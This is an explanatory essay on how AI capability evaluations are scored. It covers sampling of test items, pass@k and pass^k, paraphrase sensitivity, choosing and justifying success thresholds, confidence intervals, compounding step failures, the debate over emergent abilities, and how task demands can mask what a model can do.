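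About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. An evaluator testing for such a concept has a reference class problem before writing any queries, because people who define the concept differently will disagree about which queries count.

The reviewers also recorded where the test items came from. In 12.3% of cases the authors relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning data already at hand, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. The mix of queries in such a benchmark is whatever suited the people who first collected the data, perhaps for an exam. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues recommend that more do, which would stop authors from favouring queries by accident. It would not settle which mix is right, because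 authors would still have to choose what to sample from. Random draws from a school textbook and from a shop's receipts would give different proportions of sums with carrying.

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually cannot tell whether a score just above a threshold is due to chance.

These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which strongly influence what the public hears about new models. Still, many articles would have to be misclassified to raise the 16% to an acceptable level.

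### Repeated tries at the same query

When an evaluator runs a model several times on the same query, the obvious choice is to average the results. Two other measures are also common, and they can lead to very different conclusions.

The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. It comes from work on models that write programs, and *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of programming problems, credits it to Kulal and colleagues (2019). It suits programming because a programmer with automatic checks can generate ten programs, run the checks on all of them, and keep one that passes, so the failures matter little.

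*τ-bench* (2024) introduced the other measure, pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k tries succeed. The benchmark tests agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, on customer service for a shop and an airline. If an agent cancels a traveller's booking by mistake, the traveller still loses the booking, even if the agent would probably have got it right on another try. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that these tasks suit the study of reliability because they involve long conversations, in which errors can build up.

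For a single query on which the model succeeds with probability p, and if the tries are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The score for a whole test is the average of these values over its queries. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

In practice nobody knows p. The evaluator runs n tries, with n at least as large as k, and counts c successes. She can then estimate the two measures for that query as follows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a:

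pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

These formulas cover every group of k tries she could have picked from her n. The first gives the share of groups with at least one success, and the second gives the share with only successes.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimate of pass@k given here, shows that simply substituting the observed rate c/n for p gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose p is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and an evaluator runs two tries. A quarter of the time she sees no successes and calculates 0, half the time she sees one and calculates 0.75, and a quarter of the time she sees two and calculates 1. Her average is 0.625. The proper formula gives 1 when one or both tries succeed, so its average is the true value, 0.75. For pass^k, substituting c/n for p gives a result that is too high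 on average, which makes the model look more dependable than it is.

Two hypothetical models take a test of ten questions. The steady model always solves the same eight and never the other two. The erratic model solves each of the ten with a probability of 0.8. Both have an average success rate of 0.80.

| Tries (k) | Steady model, pass@k | Steady model, pass^k | Erratic model, pass@k | Erratic model, pass^k |
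|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | almost 1 | 0.17 |

With k = 8, both models reach a threshold of 0.75 on pass@k, but only the steady model reaches it on pass^k. If the threshold is 0.9, only the erratic model reaches it on pass@k, and neither model reaches it on pass^k.

It isn't obvious which of the two models is better at the task. The steady model seems to lack something that two of the questions require. The erratic model has what it takes to answer all ten, but something seems to keep interfering with its performance. For many tasks, asking the erratic model each question nine times and taking the majority answer could make it much more dependable. The majority answer would be right about 98% of the time, whereas voting wouldn't improve the steady model's results.

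Some benchmarks therefore report more than the average. *T1-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, gives both pass@k and pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate. The result is 1 for the steady model and 0.64 for the erratic one. But the ratio should be read alongside the success rate, because a model that always solves the same one question out of ten also scores 1.

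Both measures become useless if k is large enough. As long as p is above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, so even UNIFORM, the imagined model that picks tokens at random, would eventually "pass" a test of addition. This happens quickly on multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses among four options has a pass@8 of about 90%. For any imperfect model, pass^k falls towards zero as k grows. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of succeeding on all of a hundred tries. The choice of k therefore partly determines the verdict, as does the choice of threshold.

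### Different wordings of the same query

Greedy sampling gives the same answer on every try at the same input, so pass@k equals pass^k and any model looks consistent, even if a trivial change of wording would have changed its answer. Most tests use one fixed wording. The risk is smaller in τ-bench, because a language model plays the customer and phrases the request a little differently on each run.

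*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of a question affects a model's answer. The study tested four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, two from Meta's Llama 3 family, and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. The questions came from four benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for facts and GSM8K and MATH-500 for mathematics. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks discarded those that were too close to the original or that changed its meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The researchers turned off random sampling so that any difference between answers had to come from the wording.

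They report how often a model was right on at least one paraphrase of a question and how often it was right on all of them. These measures correspond to pass@k and pass^k, with paraphrases in place of tries. The table gives some of their results, in percent, for the two factual benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | At least one paraphrase | All paraphrases |
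|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7 | 38.6 | 63.0 | 16.9 |

The average hardly moves when the wording changes, because a model loses about as many questions as it gains. The other two columns are far apart. With a threshold of 75%, GPT-4.1 would pass on TruthfulQA in the original wording, narrowly fail on the average, pass comfortably if it has to get only one paraphrase right, and fail badly if it has to get them all right.

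Even so, GPT-4.1 is much closer to the steady model than to the erratic one. If it had an independent 73.7% chance of answering each paraphrase correctly, and each question had eight paraphrases, it would get all eight right only about 9% of the time and would almost never get all of them wrong. In fact it got every paraphrase right on 58.5% of questions and every one wrong on 14.3%. So there are many questions it nearly always gets right, some it nearly always gets wrong, and others where its success depends on the wording. Taking the majority answer over the paraphrases would greatly improve the erratic model's score, but it gave GPT-4.1 75.1%, slightly less than the original wording alone.

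Faghih and colleagues call success on at least one paraphrase the model's "latent" or maximum capability. They argue that a right answer to an open question is very unlikely to be a guess, since someone guessing the capital of France has thousands of cities to choose from. That seems too generous, because a model may have narrowed the answer down to two candidates without favouring the right one. If differences in wording then lead it to pick between them at random, with equal odds, it will be right on at least one of eight paraphrases 255 times out of 256 and get full credit for the question.

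One of their own experiments also gives some reason for doubt. They had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering, hoping to bring out knowledge that the original wording had missed. Six of the seven got more questions right. But for GPT-3.5, right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in wrong answers. That gain is much smaller than the 11-point gap between its score on the original wording and its score when a right answer to at least one paraphrase is enough.

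The figures for all paraphrases may understate what the models can do. On TruthfulQA, the annotators disagreed with the automatic checks about 2% of the time. If 2% of the paraphrases ask something different, about 15% of sets of eight contain at least one faulty paraphrase, and a model could lose credit for a question by answering the faulty version correctly. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because a slight change of meaning often doesn't change the right answer. The gap also remained large on GSM8K when the researchers required two language models to agree that a paraphrase was sound.

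The results also may not carry over to the newest systems. GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 models came out in the spring of 2025, and larger models in the study were more consistent than small ones. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped. With reasoning, the share of TruthfulQA questions that the largest Qwen 3 model answered correctly in every paraphrase rose from 44.1% to 69.8%, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions.

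### Matching the measure to the claim

The right way to combine tries and wordings depends on what someone wants to conclude from the test.

| Claim about the model | Queries | Tries and wordings |
|---|---|---|
| It usually gives users the right answer | The mix that users send | Average over tries and over users' own wordings |
| Someone who can check its output can get a solution from it | The problems that person wants solved | At least one success in k, over any wording they might think of |
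| It can do a job without supervision | The mix that the job involves | Success in all k tries, and in every ordinary wording |
| It will not produce a certain harmful output | Whatever might bring that output about | At least one harmful output in k, where a high score is bad news |

In each row, k should be close to the number of tries the model will really get. For example, a programmer may be happy to generate a hundred programs overnight, but a customer will rarely explain her problem more than twice.

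The second row depends heavily on whether the user can check the outputs. If a model produces one working program in ten, a programmer with good automatic checks can find it. Someone who asks ten times for a laboratory procedure and gets one correct version may be unable to identify it without trying them all at great expense. For that person, a high pass@10 overstates what the model can help them do. An evaluator who reports pass@k for a dangerous ability should therefore specify who is supposed to recognise the success. The evaluator should also explain how the prompt was found, because the best of many prompts may have supplied part of the answer.

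For the last row, k can be very large. A model that writes an abusive reply once in a million tries would almost certainly write none in a test of ten thousand replies. If a company then uses it to send a million replies, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will be abusive.

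## Where should the threshold be set, and what goes wrong when it is fixed?

Once an evaluator has chosen her queries, wordings and tries, she can measure the model's success rate. She compares this rate with the threshold t to decide whether the model is able to do the task. Suppose she sets t at 80% for every ability she tests. Someone might ask why she chose 80%, and whether any single threshold could suit every ability.

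### Why 80% and not 79%?

Suppose a model counts as able to add if it gets at least 400 sums right on a test of 500. A model that gets 399 right fails, although if it continued at that rate it would make only two more mistakes per thousand sums than a model that got 400. A model that gets 495 right also passes, but it would make 190 fewer mistakes per thousand than the model that got 400.

This resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who accepts this and keeps removing grains will eventually have to call a single grain a heap. Similarly, one right answer in 500 hardly seems enough to make the difference between being able to add and not being able to. But if it never makes the difference, and a model that gets 400 sums right can add, then so can a model that gets 399 right, and so on down to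 a model that gets none right. Philosophers disagree about the mistake in this reasoning. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one, though nobody can know it, while others think that "this is a heap" can be partly true. Hardly anyone concludes that there are no heaps. Likewise, the lack of an obvious dividing line between models that can add and models that can't is poor evidence that they don't differ.

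The same question comes up in the theory of knowledge. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as perception or memory, that produces mostly true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory leaves the required level of reliability vague because the concept of justification is itself vague. The share of true beliefs can be less than 1.0 but must be greater than 0.50, and presumably much greater.

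That answer works well for explaining an everyday concept, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to decide whether a company may sell a model that scored 78%. She may have to pick a number, as legislators do when they choose a voting age. They have good reason to choose eighteen over six, but choosing eighteen over eighteen years and one month is arbitrary. People's political judgement doesn't improve overnight when they turn eighteen, and an evaluator who picks 80% should likewise not assume that a model gains an ability when its score reaches 80%.

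### Hitting, adding and forecasting

Even a vague threshold can't be the same for every task. A professional baseball player who gets a hit in three out of ten official at-bats is a very good hitter, but a calculator that is right three times out of ten is useless. A fixed threshold of 80% would imply that no regular player in major league history has been able to hit a baseball.

The evaluator could set a different threshold for each task, but she would need a reason for each one. In baseball, 30% is a good hit rate mainly because most professionals manage less. Comparing players with each other is a sensible way to rank them, but a poor way to test whether someone can do a thing at all. If better training raised the league average to 40%, a player who still got a hit 30% of the time would be considered a poor hitter, though he was no worse than before. And when a model does something nobody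 has tried before, there are no other results to compare it with.

The success condition can also contain its own threshold. Jaster (2020) distinguishes two ways of being better at something, which are succeeding more often (reliability) and performing better (achievement). A weather forecaster can improve by being right on more days or by being more exact. Suppose a model predicts the temperature to within three degrees on 90% of days and to within one degree on 60%. If t is 80%, the model is able to forecast the temperature when an error of three degrees counts as success, but not when the limit is one degree. An evaluator who would find it hard to justify lowering t from 80% to 60% could get the same verdict by relaxing the success condition, and few readers would notice. A report should therefore state the permitted error along with t. Harding and Sharadin include the permitted inaccuracy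 among the things an evaluator must work out before testing a model for a particular use.

### How much of the score is guesswork?

A model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses blindly on the other 40%, guessing will add about 10 percentage points to its score. So a score of 70% corresponds to knowing about 60% of the answers.

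Guesses are not always blind, however, and a model can also miss questions that it has the skills to answer. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a family of models from educational testing that allow for both. These "cognitive diagnostic models" represent a test-taker by the skills she has mastered. Each question then has a guess probability, g, which is the chance of a right answer from someone without the necessary skills, and a slip probability, s, which is the chance of a wrong answer from someone who has them. If g and s are the same for every question, and k is the share of questions for which the test-taker has the skills, then:

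expected score = k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g

which gives

k = (expected score − g) / (1 − s − g)

A score of 70% can then stand for very different amounts of knowledge.

| Assumption | g | s | Share known (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It guesses blindly among four options | 0.25 | 0 | 60% |
| It can always rule out two wrong options, then guesses | 0.50 | 0 | 40% |
| It guesses blindly, and also slips on one in ten of the questions it knows | 0.25 | 0.10 | 69% |

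The score alone doesn't show which assumption is right. An evaluator can learn something about guessing by asking the same questions without the options, although this changes the task. If she is confident that the model guesses blindly and makes no slips, she can raise the pass mark instead of adjusting the scores. A model that knows 80% of the answers would score 85%, so 85% becomes the new threshold.

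She should correct for slips if she wants to estimate the model's competence, but not if she wants to know how well it will perform for its users, who will encounter the slips too.

Guessing matters even more when one answer is much more common than the others. Jo and Wilson use the example of a program that detects a rare disease, where accuracy is often misleading. If one person in a hundred has the disease, a program that outputs "healthy" for everyone is 99% accurate but never finds a sick person. Suppose a real detector examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It finds 80 of the sick people and gives a false alarm for 5% of the healthy ones. It classifies 9,485 people correctly, so its accuracy is just under 95%, lower than that of the program that always outputs "healthy".

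Recall and precision are better measures than accuracy here. Recall is the share of sick people the detector finds, which is 80%, compared with zero for the program that always outputs "healthy". Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, which is only about 14%, because the 80 correct alarms come with 495 false ones. An evaluator could set a threshold for each measure, but she would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to find one more sick person. An accuracy threshold hides that decision because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally.

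### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model gets 85 out of 100 questions right, and the questions are a random sample from the mix that the evaluator cares about. Its success rate on that whole mix could easily be a few points higher or lower. A standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, worked out by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of such tests. One good formula, published by the statistician Edwin B. Wilson in 1927, is:

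[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a model gets 85 out of 100 questions right, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%. If the threshold t is 80%, the model has passed, but the result is also compatible with a true rate below 80%. A model with a true rate of exactly 80% would get 85 or more right about one time in eight.

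More questions make the interval narrower. With 170 right out of 200, the interval runs from 79% to 89%, which still includes 80%. With 340 right out of 400, it runs from 81% to 88%, and the evaluator can be fairly confident that the model is above the threshold. The number of questions needed grows quickly as the rate gets closer to t. She would need about 6,000 to distinguish a model that succeeds 81% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time.

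The evaluator can add a third verdict, "unresolved", to "able" and "not able" for results whose intervals include the threshold, t. This accounts for uncertainty that comparing the bare score with t ignores, and it discourages people from making much of a one-point difference. But it replaces one boundary with two, one between "able" and "unresolved" and another between "unresolved" and "not able", and a single answer can still move a model across either.

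The formula also assumes that each question provides separate evidence. Suppose the 100 questions cover 20 passages, with five questions on each, and the model gets all five right if it understands the passage and all five wrong if it doesn't. The score of 85% then comes from 17 successes in 20 rather than 85 in 100, and the interval widens to 64–95%.

Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 75%, and gives each version its own 100 questions. If the threshold is 80%, each version has about a 15% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one will pass is about 96%. If the developer reports only the best score, readers will think the model passed fairly. The developer can avoid this by choosing the version first and then testing it again on new questions.

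These intervals don't account for errors that affect every question in the same way. In classical test theory, which Jo and Wilson think nearly all current evaluations rely on, a score is the sum of a true score and random errors that average out to zero. They argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because wording, sampling settings and the surrounding context can all shift a model's results in one direction. Suppose a model scores 85% with an awkward prompt but would score 91% with a better one. With 100,000 questions, the interval would extend only about a quarter of a point either side of 85%, so it would exclude the 91% the model can reach.

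### When abilities have to work together

Suppose the threshold t is 85%, and a model correctly reads a price from a photograph of a receipt 90% of the time and correctly converts a price into another currency 90% of the time. By this threshold, it is able to do each task. But if its failures at the two tasks are independent, it succeeds at reading a price and then converting it only 81% of the time, so it is not able to do the combined task.

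Many test questions require several skills at once. Jo and Wilson describe a cognitive diagnostic model called DINA, in which a test-taker counts as having what a question requires only if she has every necessary skill. In a longer task, failures in individual steps add up quickly. The table shows how often a model completes a whole task if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and how reliable each step would have to be for the model to complete the whole task 85% of the time.

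| Number of steps | Success on the whole task at 99% per step | Rate per step needed for 85% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 85% |
| 2 | 98% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.84% |

These figures assume that failures are independent and that a single failure ruins the task. In practice, failures often occur together. If blurred receipts cause both the reading and the conversion to fail, the model might get both right as much as 90% of the time. If it never fails at both on the same receipt, it will get both right only 80% of the time. A model may also recover from its mistakes. If it can always detect a failed step and gets one more independent try, the chance of failing at each step falls from 1% to 0.01%, and it completes the hundred-step task 99% of the time instead of 37%. Someone who knows only that the model is "able" to do each step can't calculate any of these rates.

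Philosophers have found a similar problem with belief. Suppose it is rational to believe anything that is at least 99% likely. In the lottery paradox, a fair lottery has a thousand tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. But anyone who combines these beliefs will conclude that no ticket will win, which they know is false. In the related preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but says in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, there is only about a 5% chance that all of them are.

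Reliabilists about justification also face a version of this problem. In Goldman's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a belief inferred from justified beliefs is itself justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable, meaning roughly that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. If 90% is reliable enough, someone could start from a belief that is 90% likely to be true and make six inferences in a row, each of which preserves truth 90% of the time. Her final belief would count as justified, but the chance that every step had gone right would be only about 48%.

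The combination problem is less serious for abilities than for beliefs. It seems irrational to believe two things without believing that both are true. But we don't expect someone who can juggle and can ride a unicycle to be able to do both at once. The threshold account is therefore right to allow that a model may be able to do each of two things but not both at once.

The threshold account also gives the right result for Kenny's pack of cards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny used this example to argue that ability is not a kind of possibility, since in standard logics of possibility, if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Kenny would succeed half the time when asked for a red card, half the time when asked for a black one, and every time when either would do, so with a threshold above one half he has only the last of these abilities.

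An engineer who reads that a model can do each of a hundred steps may wrongly assume that it can do the whole task. If the report gives the success rate for each step, she can roughly estimate the rate for the whole task. For an important task, she should test the whole sequence, because the separate rates don't show whether failures occur together or how well the model recovers from them.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

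Fixed thresholds can also mislead us about how models improve. Suppose three successive models do sums whose answers have five digits. They get each digit right with probability 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 respectively, and mistakes in different digits are independent. An answer counts as right only if all five digits are right.

| Model | Each digit right | All five digits right | Verdict at t = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
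| First | 0.80 | 0.33 | Not able |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.59 | Not able |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.86 | Able |

The models' accuracy per digit improves steadily, but someone who looked only at the verdicts would think the third model had suddenly acquired an ability, for two reasons. First, requiring the whole answer to be right makes the success rate rise more steeply as the model gets better. When accuracy per digit is near 0.80, raising it by one percentage point adds about two points to the success rate, whereas near 0.97 it adds more than four. Second, the threshold turns any gradual rise into a jump, even when the success rate is the accuracy per digit itself.

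Researchers argued about whether something like this explained several surprising results from the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed many apparent examples, including arithmetic. People concerned about safety took this as a sign that a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

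Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of scoring rule had produced many of these jumps. When they scored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by counting the changes needed to correct each one, instead of requiring an exact match, the sudden jump became a fairly smooth improvement. Larger tests also showed that smaller models that had seemed unable to do the sums sometimes got them exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model favoured the right option over all the others. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing strict scoring rules.

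Wei answered on his blog that an exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs the answer 38, and 37 is not much better than a wildly wrong answer. This is a good defence of the scoring rule, but it doesn't show that the model's underlying skill improved suddenly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a different kind of evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave credit for smaller improvements.

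Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore showed that a jump in the success rate is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying skill, but not that skills never improve suddenly. In the addition example, a model that learned to carry might improve at several digits at once, and its accuracy per digit would then jump too. An evaluator who wants warning of a new ability should record partial successes, such as the number of correct digits, because these can rise long before a model reaches the threshold. However, the third model is much more useful than the first to someone who needs the whole answer.

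### What failure costs

An evaluator can often find a reason for choosing one threshold over another by asking what will happen if the model fails. Suppose a person who relies on the model gains b when it succeeds and loses c when it fails, compared with not using it. If it succeeds with probability p, she can expect to benefit on average when:

p × b − (1 − p) × c > 0

Moving the terms in c to the other side gives p(b + c) > c, so she should rely on the model when:

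p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is a threshold, and it can be very different for different uses of the same model.

| Use | Gain from success (b) | Loss from failure (c) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a title for a memo | £1 | £0.10 | 9% |
| Answering a routine email | £2 | £8 | 80% |
| Paying an invoice without a check | £2 | £498 | 99.6% |

A threshold of 80% is right when a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good. At 90% the ratio is nine to one, and at 99% it is 99 to one. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold of 80% to decide whether to rely on models is acting as though the ratio were always four to one.

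The formula changes if she has another way of getting the work done. If a human assistant would answer the email at a net benefit of £1, the model has to do better than that, so the threshold is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8), or 90%. Being able to check the output can lower the threshold a lot. If a working program would save a programmer an hour and she can discard a bad one after three minutes of testing, the model is worth trying as long as it succeeds more than 5% of the time.

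This way of setting the threshold also changes how much the confidence interval matters. After a score of 85 out of 100, an evaluator might report that the test doesn't settle whether the model's true rate is above 80%. Someone who needs a rate of 80% to benefit, and who has to decide today, may still do best to use the model, because 85% is a better estimate than any figure below 80%. She would have a reason to wait if she could easily test the model further, or if it would be hard to stop using it later. The rule also assumes she is willing to decide by the average outcome. If a single failure could ruin her, she may reasonably refuse to use the model even when she would benefit on average.

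When the output is harmful, the threshold becomes a maximum, and the number of uses matters as much as the rate. A model that produces abuse in 0.1% of its replies will produce about 10 abusive messages in 10,000 replies, but probably none in 50. A company that can accept at most one abusive message per 10,000 replies, on average, needs a rate of 0.01% or lower. If a test of n replies contains no abusive ones, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, she needs about 30,000 replies without an abusive one, and they have to resemble the replies the model will give in use.

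Cases like this are the reason Harding and Sharadin let the threshold depend on the ability. This is reasonable advice about what to worry about, but it causes trouble in an account of ability. If any success rate above zero is enough for a model to be able to write hate speech, even UNIFORM, which outputs random tokens, is able to write it, and Harding and Sharadin would hardly accept that. The simplest solution is to say that a model's ability to write hate speech doesn't depend on how harmful hate speech is. The harm gives a company a reason to act on a much lower success rate than it would need for a useful ability.

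### Context, degree and decision

One way to defend thresholds is to let context set them. Jaster describes someone who has driven a car only once or twice and drives very badly. If a friend asks whether she can drive, she can truthfully say yes when the car needs moving across an empty car park and no when it needs to cross a crowded city. The answers don't conflict, because counting as "able to drive" requires a higher degree of ability in the city. This explains why we can hold a baseball player and a calculator to such different standards, and why we don't need to find a single correct value of t.

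A context-dependent threshold works well in conversation, where both people usually know why the question has come up. Readers of a published test result have very different purposes. If a developer announces that its model can translate medical leaflets, a student who wants the general idea and a hospital that wants to print the translation will need different success rates, and neither can learn from the announcement whether the model is good enough. A context-dependent verdict is useful to a reader only if the evaluator also reports the success rate and the standard applied.

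This suggests reporting ability as a matter of degree. Jaster points out that nearly all general abilities come in degrees, even one as basic as pressing a button, which a child gets better at as she grows stronger. She argues that specific abilities do too, since a pianist who has drunk too much coffee may still be able to play a difficult piece here and now, but less well than an equally skilled pianist with steady hands. Storrs-Fox similarly compares Austin, who can hole a short putt but may miss it, with a professional whose ability is less liable to fail. He suggests that people's obligations might also vary by degree, so that someone often has less reason to do a thing the more likely she is to fail at it. In the same way, a user could rely on a model a little, by asking it for suggestions, without deciding whether it is able to do the job.

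Degrees avoid the sharp line between 399 and 400 right answers, but an evaluator still has choices to make. Jaster offers a simple formula for combining reliability, R, with achievement, A:

overall degree = mR + nA

The weights m and n reflect how much R and A matter in the context. To find A, Jaster scores each performance from 0 to 1 for quality and averages the scores over all the relevant situations, counting any failure to perform as zero. Suppose one translation model has an R of 0.95 and an A of 0.60, because it nearly always produces something usable but rarely anything good. A second has an R of 0.80 and an A of 0.75. If m is 0.7 and n is 0.3, the first model has the higher total, mR + nA, by 0.845 to 0.785. With the weights swapped, the second is ahead by 0.765 to 0.705. The average may also be the wrong measure of quality. Jaster suggests that we might judge an emergency doctor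 by her worst results but a pianist by her best performance. So even if ability has no threshold, there may be no single answer to which of two models is more able.

A law or a contract may also need a yes or no. If a regulation applies to models that are able to help someone make a pathogen, the people enforcing it have to decide which models those are, even though ability is a matter of degree. They need a threshold, but it can be part of the regulation instead of the definition of ability. The evaluator would then report what the model did, how often and under what conditions, and how uncertain the results are. Whoever acts on the report would choose a threshold suited to their decision. A publisher and a hospital could accept the same facts about a translation model and still disagree about whether to use it, because a bad translation would do more harm in the hospital.

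An evaluator who reports that a model succeeds 82% of the time has given a complete answer without saying whether the model is able to do the task, just as we can give a man's height without saying whether he is tall. She can still call a model "able" as shorthand when its success rate is clearly high enough for any purpose her readers are likely to have. When the rate is borderline, she should report only the number.

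Using thresholds only for decisions seems the best of these options, but the people making the decisions then have to estimate the costs and benefits. These may be very uncertain, and people may be tempted to adjust their estimates. A company that sees a score of 78% before choosing its threshold can easily find reasons why 75% is enough. It should therefore fix the threshold before the test and publish the values of b and c it used, so that others can check whether the threshold fits its planned use of the model.

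## When does a model fail at something it is able to do?

A model can fall short of even a well-chosen threshold on a task it is able to do. Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem in people and animals. In one test of self-recognition, they put a mark on an animal and watch whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. As Millière and Rathkopf note, an animal that has no motive to remove the mark will fail even if it recognises itself. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from her other language interfere, and a student who can't solve a problem in her head may solve it at once with pen and paper.

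Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a language model fail at something it is able to do. The test may require something besides the ability in question, the model may get too little computation to reach the answer, or one process inside the network may interfere with another. Each gives an evaluator a reason to doubt a low score. It is harder to know when to stop attributing a model's failures to such factors, but an evaluator needs to know that too.

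### Asking for a judgement

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses "task demand" for a challenge that a test adds to the one it is supposed to measure. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without adding a task demand. Turning the sums into stories about apples does add one, because the model also has to work out which sum to do, even though the arithmetic is the same.

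Their clearest example is grammar. To find out whether a model distinguishes "Rachelle had bought that chair" from the ungrammatical "Rachelle had bought that chairs", an evaluator can calculate the probability that the network assigns to each sentence. This is the product of the probabilities of its words (strictly, its tokens), each given the words before it:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

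An evaluator can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The model passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Alternatively, the evaluator can show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is more grammatical. The model passes if it gives the right number a higher probability than the wrong one. To pass this second test, the model also has to interpret the question and connect the sentence to its number.

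Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences in a pair, and they also asked the model a question about the pair. The pairs included 650 from BLiMP, a standard collection, and they presented every pair to each model in both orders. Sentence probabilities generally gave better results than the question. Models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, scored little better than chance on the question.

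The gap between the two methods tended to shrink as models got bigger. Hu and Frank found a similar tendency when models predicted the last word of a passage, completed patterns of digits, and answered trick questions. For the digits and the trick questions, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose between given answers. The effect of size was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). They also used the digits and the word prediction to test one OLMo model at ten stages of its training, and the less demanding method gave good results earlier. So an evaluator who relies on demanding tests is most likely to underestimate small models and models early in training.

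A less demanding test can also require less of the ability being tested. Someone who picks the right answer from a list has not shown that she could have produced it. Choosing is not always easier for a model, however. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

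Hu and Frank used only one wording of the grammar question, but Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already tried three on six models from Google and OpenAI. Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Hu and Levy suggest that if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, it is natural to look for it in these probabilities and to treat answers to prompts as performance.

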